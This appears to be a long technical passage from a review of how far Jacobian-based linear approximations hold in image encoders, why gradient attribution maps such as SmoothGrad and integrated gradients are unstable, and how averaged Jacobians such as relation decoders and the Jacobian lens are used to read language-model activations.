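These distances are tiny. Ordinary image files round pixel values to whole gray levels, which introduces an error of about 0.29 gray levels. The median departure scale is smaller than that for every encoder except DINOv2. Along the leading direction, four of the encoders had typically departed by the smallest step tested. The Jacobian predicts the largest effect in this direction, 130 to 220 times as large as in a random direction.

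Random perturbations look like fine static, so Szymkowiak and colleagues tested whether the linear prediction holds for longer under smoother changes. For the three encoders trained on labels, they restricted the perturbations to bands of spatial frequency. The median departure scales were still only 0.07 to 0.40 gray levels, although in the smoothest band they were two to three times the unrestricted value for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. Images with more fine texture, such as grass or foliage, tended to have longer departure scales. For the same three encoders, unusual photographs and computer-generated images gave medians between 0.07 and 0.20.

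### The response beyond the departure scale

Along random directions, the embedding at first moves farther than the Jacobian predicts. The median ratio of actual to predicted movement peaks at a step of 0.66 to 3.7 gray levels, depending on the encoder, and is below 1 again by 4 to 20 gray levels. The peak ranges from 1.3 in ResNet-50 to 8.0 in CLIP. The movement also turns away from the predicted direction, and in six of the seven encoders the mean cosine between the two is below 0.5 before the perturbation reaches one gray level.

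From the start, the embedding changes less than predicted along the leading direction. At 1.17 gray levels, the squared length of the response is at most 3.2 per cent of its predicted value. The encoder is extremely sensitive to the first small step in this direction and much less sensitive to further change.

The Jacobian is also wrong about the directions in which it predicts no change in the output. ResNet-50 has 150,528 input values and 2,048 outputs, so these directions span at least 98.6 per cent of the input dimensions. In most images, once a change along such a direction reaches about one gray level, the trained encoders respond as strongly as the Jacobian predicts for an ordinary random direction.

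To see why, Szymkowiak and colleagues recomputed the Jacobian along the path in four encoders. The response is the sum of many small movements, each given by the Jacobian at the point reached so far:

Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x) = ∫ J(x + tu)u dt, for t from 0 to η.

As the image moves away from x, these movements get larger and change direction. At first the increase in size dominates and the response overshoots. Later the movements point in such different directions that they partly cancel. The alignment between the current movement and the initial one (1 is perfect) fell below 0.5 at about 0.3 gray levels in the three encoders trained on labels, and at 0.6 in DINOv2. It was below 0.1 beyond 1.0 to 2.7 gray levels, where the Jacobian at x gives almost no information about how the embedding is moving.

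### Depth and training

Before training, the departure scale depends heavily on the architecture. It was 0.26 gray levels in ResNet-50, 6.9 in ViT-S/16 and 13.2 in ConvNeXt-T, a roughly fiftyfold range. After training, the three scales were within a factor of 1.3 of each other.

Szymkowiak and colleagues found the same convergence across depths in ResNets with 8 to 218 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds per depth. At initialisation, the departure scale was almost exactly inversely proportional to depth. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth.

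The first half of this result fits the theory of shattered gradients, since the Jacobians of deeper untrained networks change faster. The second half limits how far that theory applies to trained networks. Training also shortened the linear range in all three ImageNet architectures, which would be unexpected if training simply repaired shattering. But Balduzzi and colleagues measured a different quantity, the correlation between gradients at unrelated inputs, and that correlation could improve in a network even as its departure scale shrinks.

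Most of the shortening happens early in training. In a ConvNeXt-T tracked over 128 training passes through ImageNet, the median departure scale stayed above 13 gray levels for the first third of the first pass, fell to 1.4 by the end of that pass, and finished at 0.17.

The departure scale also depends on the training labels. In ResNet-18s that memorised randomly shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, it was 2.5 to 3.2 times as long as in networks trained on the true labels. This is surprising because Gamba and colleagues found that partly random labels made a network's output bend more. However, they measured the absolute bend in the logits around training images, while the departure scale measures the embedding's error relative to its own linear prediction, here on test images. When Szymkowiak and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet encoders on shuffled labels, the departure scale became five times as long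 in ViT-S/16 but did not change in ResNet-50.

### Why neighbouring gradients can agree when the linear range is short

Zhang and Wu found that gradients hardly change from one region to the next, while Szymkowiak and colleagues found that linear predictions fail within a fraction of a gray level. These results are compatible because the studies differ in several respects.

Distance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and Wu's longest step was 0.9 gray levels per pixel, six times ResNet-50's departure scale of 0.15. Its total length was smaller, at 0.1 compared with 0.23 when pixels run from 0 to 1, because an MNIST digit has only 784 pixels while ResNet-50's input has 150,528 values. The per-pixel figure is the better guide for random directions, since a random step of length η in d dimensions typically moves only about η/√d towards any particular border.

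Zhang and Wu compared the directions of one readout's gradients and ignored their lengths. The function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) would get a perfect score on their test because its gradient always points the same way, but the function soon outgrows its linear prediction. In five of the seven encoders, the size ratio typically went outside the tolerance before the cosine did. An embedding also has many coordinates, and some may be nonlinear while others are linear. If Φ(x) = (x₁, 10x₂²), a readout of the first coordinate has the same gradient everywhere, although the embedding as a whole soon departs from its linear prediction.

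Still, the difference in quantity cannot be the whole explanation. The alignment measurements compare Jacobians with each other at different points along the path, and they show that the Jacobians change quickly.

Zhang and Wu moved at right angles to the gradients of all the logits, so the linear prediction for their readout was zero and a size ratio would have required dividing by zero. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested random directions and the most sensitive directions, and found that the linear range was shortest along the most sensitive ones.

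A network with three hidden layers that distinguishes handwritten digits computes a simpler function than an encoder of photographs does. Depth may matter less than we would expect from the path-counting argument, because trained CIFAR-10 ResNets had similar departure scales at 8 and 218 layers. Nobody has separated the effects of depth, data and task by running both tests on the same trained network.

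Szymkowiak and colleagues draw a further conclusion from Zhang and Wu's result, which is that the linear range can extend over many linear regions.

### Training networks to stay linear for longer

One can train a network to keep its gradients constant over a larger neighbourhood. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, start from the distance between an input and the nearest border. If hidden unit i has pre-activation zᵢ, and the gradient of zᵢ with respect to the input is ∇zᵢ, the distance is

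the minimum over i of |zᵢ| / ‖∇zᵢ‖.

Within this distance, the network's Jacobian is guaranteed not to change. Maximising it directly is difficult, partly because only the closest unit affects the result. Lee and colleagues therefore add a smoother penalty to the training loss, averaged over the hidden units:

‖∇zᵢ‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |zᵢ|).

The first term discourages pre-activations from changing quickly as the input changes. The second term, weighted by the constant C, pushes pre-activations away from zero, where the unit would switch.

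In a four-layer MNIST network, the penalty raised the median guaranteed distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092 while accuracy stayed at 98 per cent. Allowing accuracy to fall by one percentage point raised the distance to 0.0297. In the ordinary network, each of the 10,000 test digits had its own linear region. In the most strongly penalised network, the digits occupied 8,523 regions, some of which contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as 1s and 7s.

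The benefit was much smaller in a realistic network, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs in 256 categories. Finding the guaranteed distance took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient of the correct logit changed when every pixel could move by up to 8 gray levels, adding up the absolute changes in all the gradient's entries. For random points in that neighbourhood, the median change fell from 777 to 732, or about 6 per cent, though the worst case fell by 28 per cent. Even these figures may overstate the gain in directional agreement, because the measure depends on the gradient's length, and a penalty on the gradients of hidden units can shorten the output's gradient.

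Later work mostly sought local linearity to improve *adversarial robustness*, or resistance to small image changes designed to cause errors. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite two penalties from 2019. Qin and colleagues penalise the error of the linear approximation to the training loss, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the loss's curvature along the sign of its gradient. Both penalties apply to the loss, which is a single number, so they don't require the rest of the embedding to respond linearly.

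The standard defence, *adversarial training*, trains the network on images altered, within a set limit, to increase its loss. Lee and colleagues point out that robustness and stable gradients are different goals. Robustness requires the output to change little when the image is altered, but a gradient is stable if it stays the same, even if it is large.

In tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues, adversarial training made some ResNet-50s far less sensitive to small image changes but did not make the Jacobian more accurate over larger ones. These networks were trained with a limit on the total length of the change to the image. Across seven limits, the median departure scale was 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels, compared with 0.23 without adversarial training. Over the same range of limits, the mean squared length of the linear prediction fell by a factor of about 1,700. At the largest limit, the squared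 response peaked at 658 times its predicted value.

Adversarial training worked better when it limited the change to each pixel. With limits of 1, 2 and 4 gray levels per pixel, ResNet-50's median linear range rose from 0.23 gray levels to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.38 respectively, but with a limit of 8 it fell to 0.09. A limit of 4 also roughly tripled the linear range in ConvNeXt-T, to 0.42, and in ViT-S/16, to 0.77. None of the 13 adversarially trained encoders reached a median of one gray level.

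Balduzzi and colleagues changed the initialisation instead of the loss. Their "looks linear" initialisation prevents shattering at the start of training, and in preliminary experiments it let them train networks of about 200 layers without skip connections. They do not report how linear such a network remains after training.

### Agreement across a dataset

Gradients at distant images may still agree even if the network is linear only over a short range around each image, so their agreement needs a separate test. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*. For each of a network's ten outputs, they computed the gradient and the constant term at all 60,000 training images. They then replaced each output's local affine maps with their average and used the ten averages to classify the test images. They also grouped each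 output's maps into clusters of similar ones and used each cluster's average for the images in it.

| Network | Full network | One map per output | Ten maps per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 128 units | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% |

The averaged map preserves most of the small network's accuracy, but in Inception-v3, a much deeper image classifier, it does no better than guessing. Inception's local maps still have a simple structure, since ten per output recover 96.6 per cent. This resembles the earlier case where gradients form a few consistent groups pointing in different directions, and averaging hides those groups.

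To assign each test image to a cluster, Sattelberg and colleagues first computed the full network's gradient and constant term at that image. The choice of cluster can itself carry information about the digit. The ten-map figures therefore need some caution, and the ten maps could not replace the network as a classifier.

The small network's result may also be due in large part to the data. Its averaged map was nearly as accurate as the best linear classifier for MNIST, a dataset that Sattelberg and colleagues describe as already close to linear. A network can classify such data well with similar gradients at every image, which might not be possible on a harder dataset.

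## Why gradient-based attributions are unstable

An image classifier's gradient has an entry for every colour value of every pixel, so one can display it as a picture. In this *saliency map*, a pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. The map shows only the local decoding direction at one image, but people read it as an *attribution*, an account of which parts of the input the prediction depends on. Gradients in image networks can change over distances of less than one gray level per pixel, so two images that look the same can have very different maps.

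Many maps also drop the gradient's signs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs. It suggests that the sign depends on context, since brightening a ball might raise the "ball" score when the background is dark and lower it when the background is bright. Without signs, the gradients g and −g produce the same map, so an unchanged map does not prove that the local decoding direction stayed the same.

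### Near-identical images with different maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They looked for changes of at most 8 gray levels per pixel that altered the attribution map but not the predicted class. They compared maps by the rank correlation across all pixels and by the overlap between the 1,000 highest-valued pixels of each.

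Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 gray levels reduced the overlap to below 30 per cent on average, compared with about 2 per cent for two random sets of pixels. The overall shape of the maps changed much less, so the overlap score exaggerates the visible change. Perturbations optimised over 300 steps changed the maps far more. In one photograph, the bright area moved from a truck to the cloud above it.

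Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. Given an image x and a target map t, they searched for an image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where h is the map, f is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each region, which gives such a search nothing to follow. They therefore searched on a copy of the network with a smooth substitute for the ReLU, called softplus, and tested the finished image on the original. They did this for 100 images with each of six attribution methods on VGG-16, an older image classifier. The new maps closely matched their targets by three similarity measures, including the Pearson correlation. No image changed class, and the median change in the output was about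 0.001.

A third measure of instability compares the change in the map with the change in the image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define the *local Lipschitz estimate* as

L(x) = max ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the maximum is over all x′ within a distance ε of x. They searched for the worst x′ with a budget of 200 map computations, or 40 for slower methods. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found a nearly identical image to which a ResNet gave almost the same probability, 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but whose map was very different.

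For plain gradients, a high L can come from a sharp turn in the gradient, a long gradient or a nearby border. Take the four-wedge function, f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), at the point (0.1, 1). The nearest border is 0.1 away, and the gradient changes there by (1, 0), a vector of length 1. So L is 10 if ε is a little more than 0.1, and 0 if it is less. At (0.01, 1), L rises to 100, although the two gradients are the same. Doubling f doubles both gradients, and so doubles L. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value is ideal in itself, and use L only to compare methods.

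### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Sometimes the gradient really does differ between the two images, and both maps are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the saliency method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image. Dombrowski and colleagues explain how the gradient can change while the score stays the same. The images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it, so a short move along a sharply curved part of the surface turns the gradient. For softplus networks, they prove that the unit gradient changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance moved along it. In a ReLU network, the surface is flat inside each region and can bend only at the borders.

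Comparing the activation patterns at the two images tests for this cause. If the patterns match, the gradients are identical, and the network is affine along the whole line between the images, as Lee and colleagues point out. If the patterns differ, the next step is to compute both gradients and compare their directions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compared gradients along lines from images to adversarial copies that the network misclassified. The gradients along these lines differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250 per cent on average.

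Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a score of the form φ(w·x), but this example is misleading. The score is a ridge function, so its gradient always lies along w, and a small change in x scales every entry of the gradient by the same factor. Their experiments rescale each attribution map to sum to 1, which would cancel this change. For a rescaled map to change, the score must depend on more than one direction in the input.

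The map can also change because of a part of the gradient that has no effect on the prediction. A classifier converts its logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …).

Adding the same function q(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(q(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every input, but every logit's gradient changes by ∇q. Since q can be any function, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit's gradient can have any structure without affecting the classifier's decisions.

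Suppose a network's logits for two classes are x₁ + 5ReLU(x₂) and 5ReLU(x₂). The softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which is x₁. The first logit's gradient is (1, 5) where x₂ is positive and (1, 0) where it is negative, so a gradient map of that logit mostly highlights x₂ in the first region and highlights only x₁ in the second. The gradient of the difference is (1, 0) in both regions.

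*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16. Heatmaps based on logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, regardless of class, after an alteration that left all the probabilities unchanged. Heatmaps based on probabilities stayed the same.

Repeating the comparison with the difference between two logits, or with the log-odds of the class, tests for this cause. If the maps then agree, the disagreement came from the part of the logits that softmax cancels out. Ghorbani and colleagues used the logit of the predicted class, so this part may account for some of the instability they measured.

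Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit maps look sensible, even if their structure is arbitrary, because a logit also acts as a rough model of how likely an image is within its class. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra training term that made this implicit model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each map marked as least important. Maps from networks with a better implicit model identified unimportant pixels more reliably, even when tested on an ordinary network. Improving the implicit model reduced the network's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. If they are right, a sensible-looking map may partly show what images of the class look like rather than what the classifier used to tell the classes apart.

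The remaining cause is estimation error. Backpropagation computes a plain gradient exactly, apart from rounding, but many attribution methods rely on samples. LIME, for example, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Computing the map several times for the same image shows how much it varies from sampling alone. If these maps differ as much as the maps of the two images do, the comparison is no evidence that anything in the network changed. Taking four times as many random samples should roughly halve the error. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found methods such as LIME less stable than gradient methods, and sampling error may be part of the reason.

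### SmoothGrad averages over nearby regions

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that saliency maps look noisy because the gradient fluctuates over tiny distances. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a path too short for the eye to notice any change in the image, and the derivatives varied widely. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients:

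SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + noise).

SmoothGrad recommends averaging the gradients at about 50 noisy copies of the input x, with a noise standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. That is 26 to 51 gray levels, far beyond the departure scale of any encoder in the previous section, so the average includes gradients that may have little in common with the gradient at x.

In a ReLU network, SmoothGrad is a weighted average of the gradients of different regions, where each weight is the probability that a noisy copy of the input lands in that region. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both coordinates of the point (0.1, 1) in the four-wedge function, about 84 per cent of the copies land where the gradient is (2, 1) and 16 per cent where it is (1, 1), so the average is (1.84, 1). At (−0.1, 1), on the other side of the border, the weights are reversed and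 the average is (1.16, 1). Averaging reduces the angle between the gradients at these two points from 18 degrees to 12.

The average is also the exact gradient of a blurred version of f, whose value at x is the mean of f over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore describes the blurred function correctly, but the network may behave differently at x.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that they could recover the original map from a manipulated image either by using SmoothGrad or by replacing the ReLUs with softplus when computing the map. For a network with a single unit, they proved that the softplus gradient equals a SmoothGrad average over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution. In deeper networks, the two methods gave similar-looking maps, but softplus needed one gradient computation instead of 10 to 50.

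SmoothGrad introduces error because some of its noisy copies contain pixel values that no image can have. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that up to about 12.6 per cent of the noise comes from this source. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye because they had no ground truth, and they did not settle whether the network uses the noise they removed.

### Integrated gradients average along a path

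A plain gradient can be zero even when a feature determined the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

Their method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a *baseline* x′, such as a black image. It averages each feature's derivative along the straight line from x′ to x, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

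IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

In the example, the path from 0 to 2 crosses one border, at x = 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the attributions of all the features add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called *completeness*.

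Most software approximates the integral by taking the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the slopes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 1.2, which is 20 per cent too high. The trapezoidal rule, which adds a point at the end of the path and gives the two end points half weight, happens to give the correct value of 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur showed how to compute the integral exactly in ReLU networks. They find every border the path crosses, one layer at a time, multiply each piece's gradient by the change in the input over that piece, and add up the results. They used this method to check the usual approximation on three CIFAR-10 networks.

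| Network | Pieces on the path | Error of the usual approximation | Points for 5% error, usual sum | Points for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

All the figures are averages, and the last two columns leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points. The usual approximation does badly partly because people add points only until the attributions roughly satisfy completeness. This check constrains only the sum of the attributions, so errors in different pixels can cancel. A few hundred points are usually enough to pass it, even though they miss most of the regions on the path.

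Averaging along a path made maps harder to manipulate. Of the three methods that Ghorbani and colleagues attacked, integrated gradients was the most resistant.

### What an average hides

Both methods can conceal gradients that point in opposite directions. Consider the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1),

which rises with slope 1 up to x = 1 and then falls with slope −1. At the peak, SmoothGrad averages equal numbers of 1s and −1s and gives zero, the same as for a function that ignores x. Integrated gradients from 0 to 2 also gives zero, because the rise and the fall cancel. At x = 1.5 it gives +0.5, although increasing x there would *lower* the output.

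SmoothGrad averages signed derivatives across a neighbourhood of the input, so a pixel whose effect changes sign there fades from the map, and a pixel with a weak but consistent effect can look more important. Averaging the squared derivatives, which gives the diagonal entries of the gradient second-moment matrix, would keep the first pixel bright. Comparing the two averages would show whether a pixel that is dark in the SmoothGrad map has no effect or has effects that cancel.

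The result also depends on which regions the path visits. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight path, x₁ is the smaller value, so it gets all the credit. If the path instead raises x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 3, the output rises only during the second step, so x₂ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

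### Stability is not faithfulness

An attribution method that returns the same map for every image has a local Lipschitz estimate of zero and a perfect overlap score, but provides no information about the network. Adding more noise can push SmoothGrad towards this extreme. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on how fast SmoothGrad's map can change with the input, proportional to the network's largest gradient divided by the noise level. Doubling the noise therefore halves the bound for any network, even if the smoother map doesn't describe that network any better.

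*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes testing saliency maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or throughout the network, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't be used to learn what the network learned, so a constant map fails the test.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of this test depends on the data. Plain gradients passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. So did Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the ReLUs. When an image contains a single object on a plain background, any method may have little else to highlight.

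Even an exact gradient can leave most of a prediction unexplained. Within a region, a ReLU network computes Wx + b, and the gradient gives only W. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) classified images using each part alone in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*. A small MNIST network was 97.9 per cent accurate with Wx alone, compared with 98.2 with both parts. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.7 per cent with both parts, 58.9 with b alone and 5.6 with Wx alone. Although b is constant within a region, it carries information about the image because it depends on which units are on.

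The division between Wx and b also depends on which pixel value counts as zero. Adding a constant to every image, and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate, moves part of the output from one term to the other without changing any prediction. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) showed that this shift changed the maps of many attribution methods. The shift leaves the plain gradient unchanged but alters any map that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values.

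Some failures follow from the properties people require of an attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, linearity requires each feature to get the same attribution as if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

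With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′), however f behaves between x′ and x. At x = 1.5, the rising and falling function above and the straight line x/3 both get an attribution of 0.5, although the first is falling there and the second is rising. Linearity extends the argument to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, no test based on such attributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether increasing a feature raises the output. The plain gradient does show whether the output rises, but only for infinitesimal changes.

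Another impossibility result concerns whether an attribution stays the same after retraining. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. Two equally good models, trained from different random seeds, can rank these features in opposite orders of importance. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, while a stable ranking must be the same for both models. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it reports a tie, in which case it is not complete, because it does not order every pair of features. They found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models makes the ranking stable, but symmetric features then tie. Like an average over regions, the averaged ranking does not show that the individual models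 disagree.

Recent evaluations still measure stability in ways that can mislead. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces a new attribution method, reports the local Lipschitz estimate and two similar measures, each from ten samples per input. If the attribution map differs in 5 per cent of the neighbourhood, ten random samples miss that part 60 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that the usual measures count the network's instability as the attribution method's, and proposes a measure that separates the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting several measures and any disagreements between them. It cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that came first on one faithfulness measure often came last on another.

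Whether an attribution should be steadier than the network depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model needs to see every influence, including erratic ones, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs only those that persist across similar inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question before running the model many times to answer it. For example, one can test whether a watermark on X-rays affects a diagnosis by altering the watermark and seeing how often the diagnosis changes.

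## Averaged Jacobians in language models

Golden (2025) showed that a linear map can reproduce a language model's output almost exactly, for models including Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. The method computes a new map for every prompt, so the result is not evidence that language models are nearly linear, and it does not show whether the maps for different prompts agree.

The method works because each nonlinear step in these models, like SiLU, multiplies its input by a factor that depends on the input. Normalisation divides a vector by its size, and attention sums vectors using weights computed from the prompt. Golden computes these factors for one prompt and treats them as constants when differentiating, which leaves only linear operations. The resulting matrix, called the *detached Jacobian*, gives the model's output when multiplied by the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens.

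This implies little, as the function f(x) = x² shows. If we write it as x times x and freeze the first factor at 3, it becomes the linear function 3x, which gives the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. The frozen slope of 3 also differs from the derivative of x² at x = 3, which is 6. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the detached and ordinary Jacobians are equal, and f(x) = J(x)x holds exactly. The four-wedge function from the first section is an example, but its gradient still changes from wedge to wedge.

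Researchers can find out whether one map works for many inputs only by keeping it fixed and testing it on new inputs. They usually build such a map by averaging ordinary Jacobians.

### Averaging over one relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested fixed maps on facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Each fact links a subject (Miles Davis) to an object (trumpet) through a relation (plays the instrument). For each relation, they looked for one affine map that takes the model's representation of any subject to a prediction of the object. They build the map as follows:

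1. Choose eight subjects and write a prompt for each, such as "Miles Davis plays the". Put the other seven facts in front of it, so that the model is likely to continue with an instrument.
2. Record the activation vector s at the subject's last token in a chosen layer, and the last-layer vector o from which the model predicts the next word.
3. Compute the Jacobian W of o with respect to s, and the constant b = o − Ws, which makes the linear prediction exact for that subject.
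4. Average the eight Jacobians and the eight constants.
5. For a new subject, compute βWs + b and apply the model's output layer to get a word.

Hernandez and colleagues found that averaging the linear predictions from the eight examples underestimates how much o changes between subjects. They therefore multiply W by a constant β, chosen once for each language model and greater than 1 (setting β to 1 would leave the average unchanged). They link the underestimate to layer normalisation, which rescales vectors entering and leaving the computation. As a result, the averaged Jacobian can have roughly the right direction but the wrong size.

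Their dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 facts. Most experiments use GPT-J, an open language model, and only the about 5,500 facts it gets right. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the decoder's top word matches the model's. In 48 per cent of the relations, the decoder matched the model for more than half of the subjects.

The decoders beat random guessing on most relations but did poorly on some, including those linking a company to its CEO and a tool to the task it performs. The test includes only facts the model gets right, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model computes these answers in a way that one affine map does not capture.

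The decoder was also more faithful than simpler maps that added a fixed vector to s, decoded s directly, or used a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. The comparison with regression favours derivatives, because the regression has only eight data points from which to estimate thousands of weights per output, while a single Jacobian contains the slope in every direction.

How linear a relation appears also depends on the layer. Hernandez and colleagues searched for the best layer for each relation, so their figures describe favourable cases. Faithfulness was low when they applied the method to the subject's initial embedding, before the early layers had added information about the subject.

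These results are indirect evidence that Jacobians agree within a relation. The top word can match the model's even if the output vector is partly wrong, and Jacobians can differ in directions along which the subjects never vary. Faithfulness can also be low when the Jacobians agree but the constants differ, as in the earlier example of two clusters with equal gradients.

A decoder can also be used in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one subtracts the output vector for "trumpet" from the one for "guitar", multiplies the difference by an approximate inverse of W, and adds the result to s. Hernandez and colleagues report that such edits can control the model's answer. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the map than matching its predictions alone, because the rest of the model computes the answer from the edited activations.

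### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) average Jacobians over ordinary text instead of over one relation. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, translates an activation vector from the middle of a model into a ranked list of words.

It builds on the *logit lens*. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer. This works well near the end of the model but often gives meaningless words earlier on, because the layers need not use the same coordinates. The Jacobian lens first converts the earlier vector into the last layer's coordinates with an averaged Jacobian:

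J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h)).

Here h_t is the activation vector at token position t in the chosen layer, h_final,t′ is the last-layer vector at position t′, and norm is the model's final normalisation. The expectation E covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. Each sequence has 8,256 such pairs (t, t′), so the lens averages about 8 million Jacobians.

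In practice, Gurnee and colleagues differentiate the sum of the last-layer vectors over all positions to avoid computing each Jacobian separately. This weights every pair of positions equally. Summing instead of averaging only changes the overall scale, which the final normalisation removes. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses a similar sum to fit the lens to Mamba, a type of language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state.

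Each row of W_U J is the average gradient of one token's score, ignoring the final normalisation. The lens therefore reads out each token using the mean of many local decoding directions.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the averaging is essential because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the concept's particular role in that prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of the planet fourth from the sun. A stronger representation of Mars might mainly make the model more likely to output "red" there, whereas in most other contexts it would make "Mars" more likely. The average should keep the link to "Mars" because that link is common to many contexts.

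Unlike the relation decoders, the lens has no constant term. It therefore estimates which words a vector promotes, and we shouldn't expect it to reproduce the model's output. The constant can matter a lot, as it did in ResNet-50.

### Tests of the lens

To test the lens, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept, like Mars in the example above, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets. It also beat the *tuned lens*, an affine map for each layer trained to match the model's final output. The tuned lens tended to recover the answer and miss the intermediate concept.

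The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a lens that shows the eventual output is less useful for studying the steps before it.

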